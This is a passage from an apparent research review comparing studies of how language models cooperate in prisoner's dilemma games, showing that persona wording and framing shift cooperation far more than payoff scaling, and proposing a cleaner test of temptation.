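Scaling the payoffs had no visible effect in Kundu and colleagues' study, but it changed the behaviour of every model that Huynh and colleagues tested. This may be because Kundu and colleagues only scaled the payoffs up, while most of the changes in the other study came from scaling them down. Claude Haiku 4.5, which was in both studies, cooperated 45% of the time in the repeated game at the original scale and 44% at ten times that scale. Kundu and colleagues also took only ten samples per setting, with standard errors of up to about 17 points, so they could easily have missed a small effect.

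Their single-round game has another drawback for studying temptation. When the prompt didn't mention similarity, the newer models defected essentially every time. Raising T in that version would have no visible effect, even if the models were highly sensitive to the payoffs, because cooperation was already close to zero.

### The same payoffs in different words

*The Butterfly Effect in LLM Social Simulations* (Ye, Cao and colleagues, October 2026) shows how much cooperation can change while the payoffs stay fixed. Two copies of a model played ten rounds with R at 3, S at 0 and T at 5, for a greed of 2. The experiment varied how the prompt presented the agent's persona, the game and the history of play, with 30 runs of each version.

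GPT-5.2 cooperated 98.2% of the time with a persona in plain format and 23.0% of the time with a descriptive version of the same persona. The table gives the largest difference between any two versions, in percentage points.

| What changed | GPT-5.2 | Claude Haiku 4.5 | Gemini 2.5 Flash | DeepSeek-V3.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Format of the persona | 75.2 | 77.7 | 36.0 | 7.7 |
| Framing of the game | 19.3 | 3.3 | 9.0* | 8.8 |
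| Format of the history | 6.2 | 2.7* | 13.8* | 1.0* |

\* Not statistically significant.

The researchers intended the personas to be equivalent, but two descriptions of the same character can differ in what they suggest about cooperation. Some of the 75 points may therefore reflect a real difference in instructions. That would still be a problem for someone studying payoffs, who has to choose some wording and may not notice what it suggests.

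Interaction can magnify such differences. When GPT-5.2 played against four fixed strategies, changing the persona from plain to descriptive shifted its cooperation by 27 points on average. When it played a copy of itself with the same persona, the shift was 75 points, perhaps because each copy's defections provoked more from the other. Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash also reacted more strongly when they played copies of themselves, but DeepSeek reacted less strongly. Interaction could magnify the effect of a payoff change in the same way, so a large change in a pair's cooperation doesn't necessarily mean that either agent initially responded strongly to the payoffs.

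These differences limit what we can learn from a payoff experiment with one prompt. Claude Haiku 4.5's cooperation varied by 8 points when the payoffs grew by a factor of 100,000, but by 78 points when Ye and colleagues changed the format of the persona. The two games weren't identical, but a payoff effect of 10 or 20 points in one prompt could plausibly disappear or reverse in another. The bonus results are more convincing because three models, two from Google and one from DeepSeek, shifted in the direction a formula predicts, while scaling the same payoffs had no noticeable effect.

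A direct test of temptation would change T alone. In the penalty game of Huynh and colleagues, a player who exploits a cooperator currently receives no penalty. If that player received a penalty of 2, there would be no greed, and with a bonus of 2, normalised greed would be 1. Normalised fear would stay at 1 throughout, and the game would remain a social dilemma until the bonus reached 6. Running each value of T at several scales and with several wordings would show whether agents respond more to temptation than to changes in scale or wording.

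Such a test would also need newer models. The models in these four papers are all older than today's leading ones, and many were small, cheap versions even when new. OpenSocialJax used more recent models, but it didn't vary temptation separately from the other rules.
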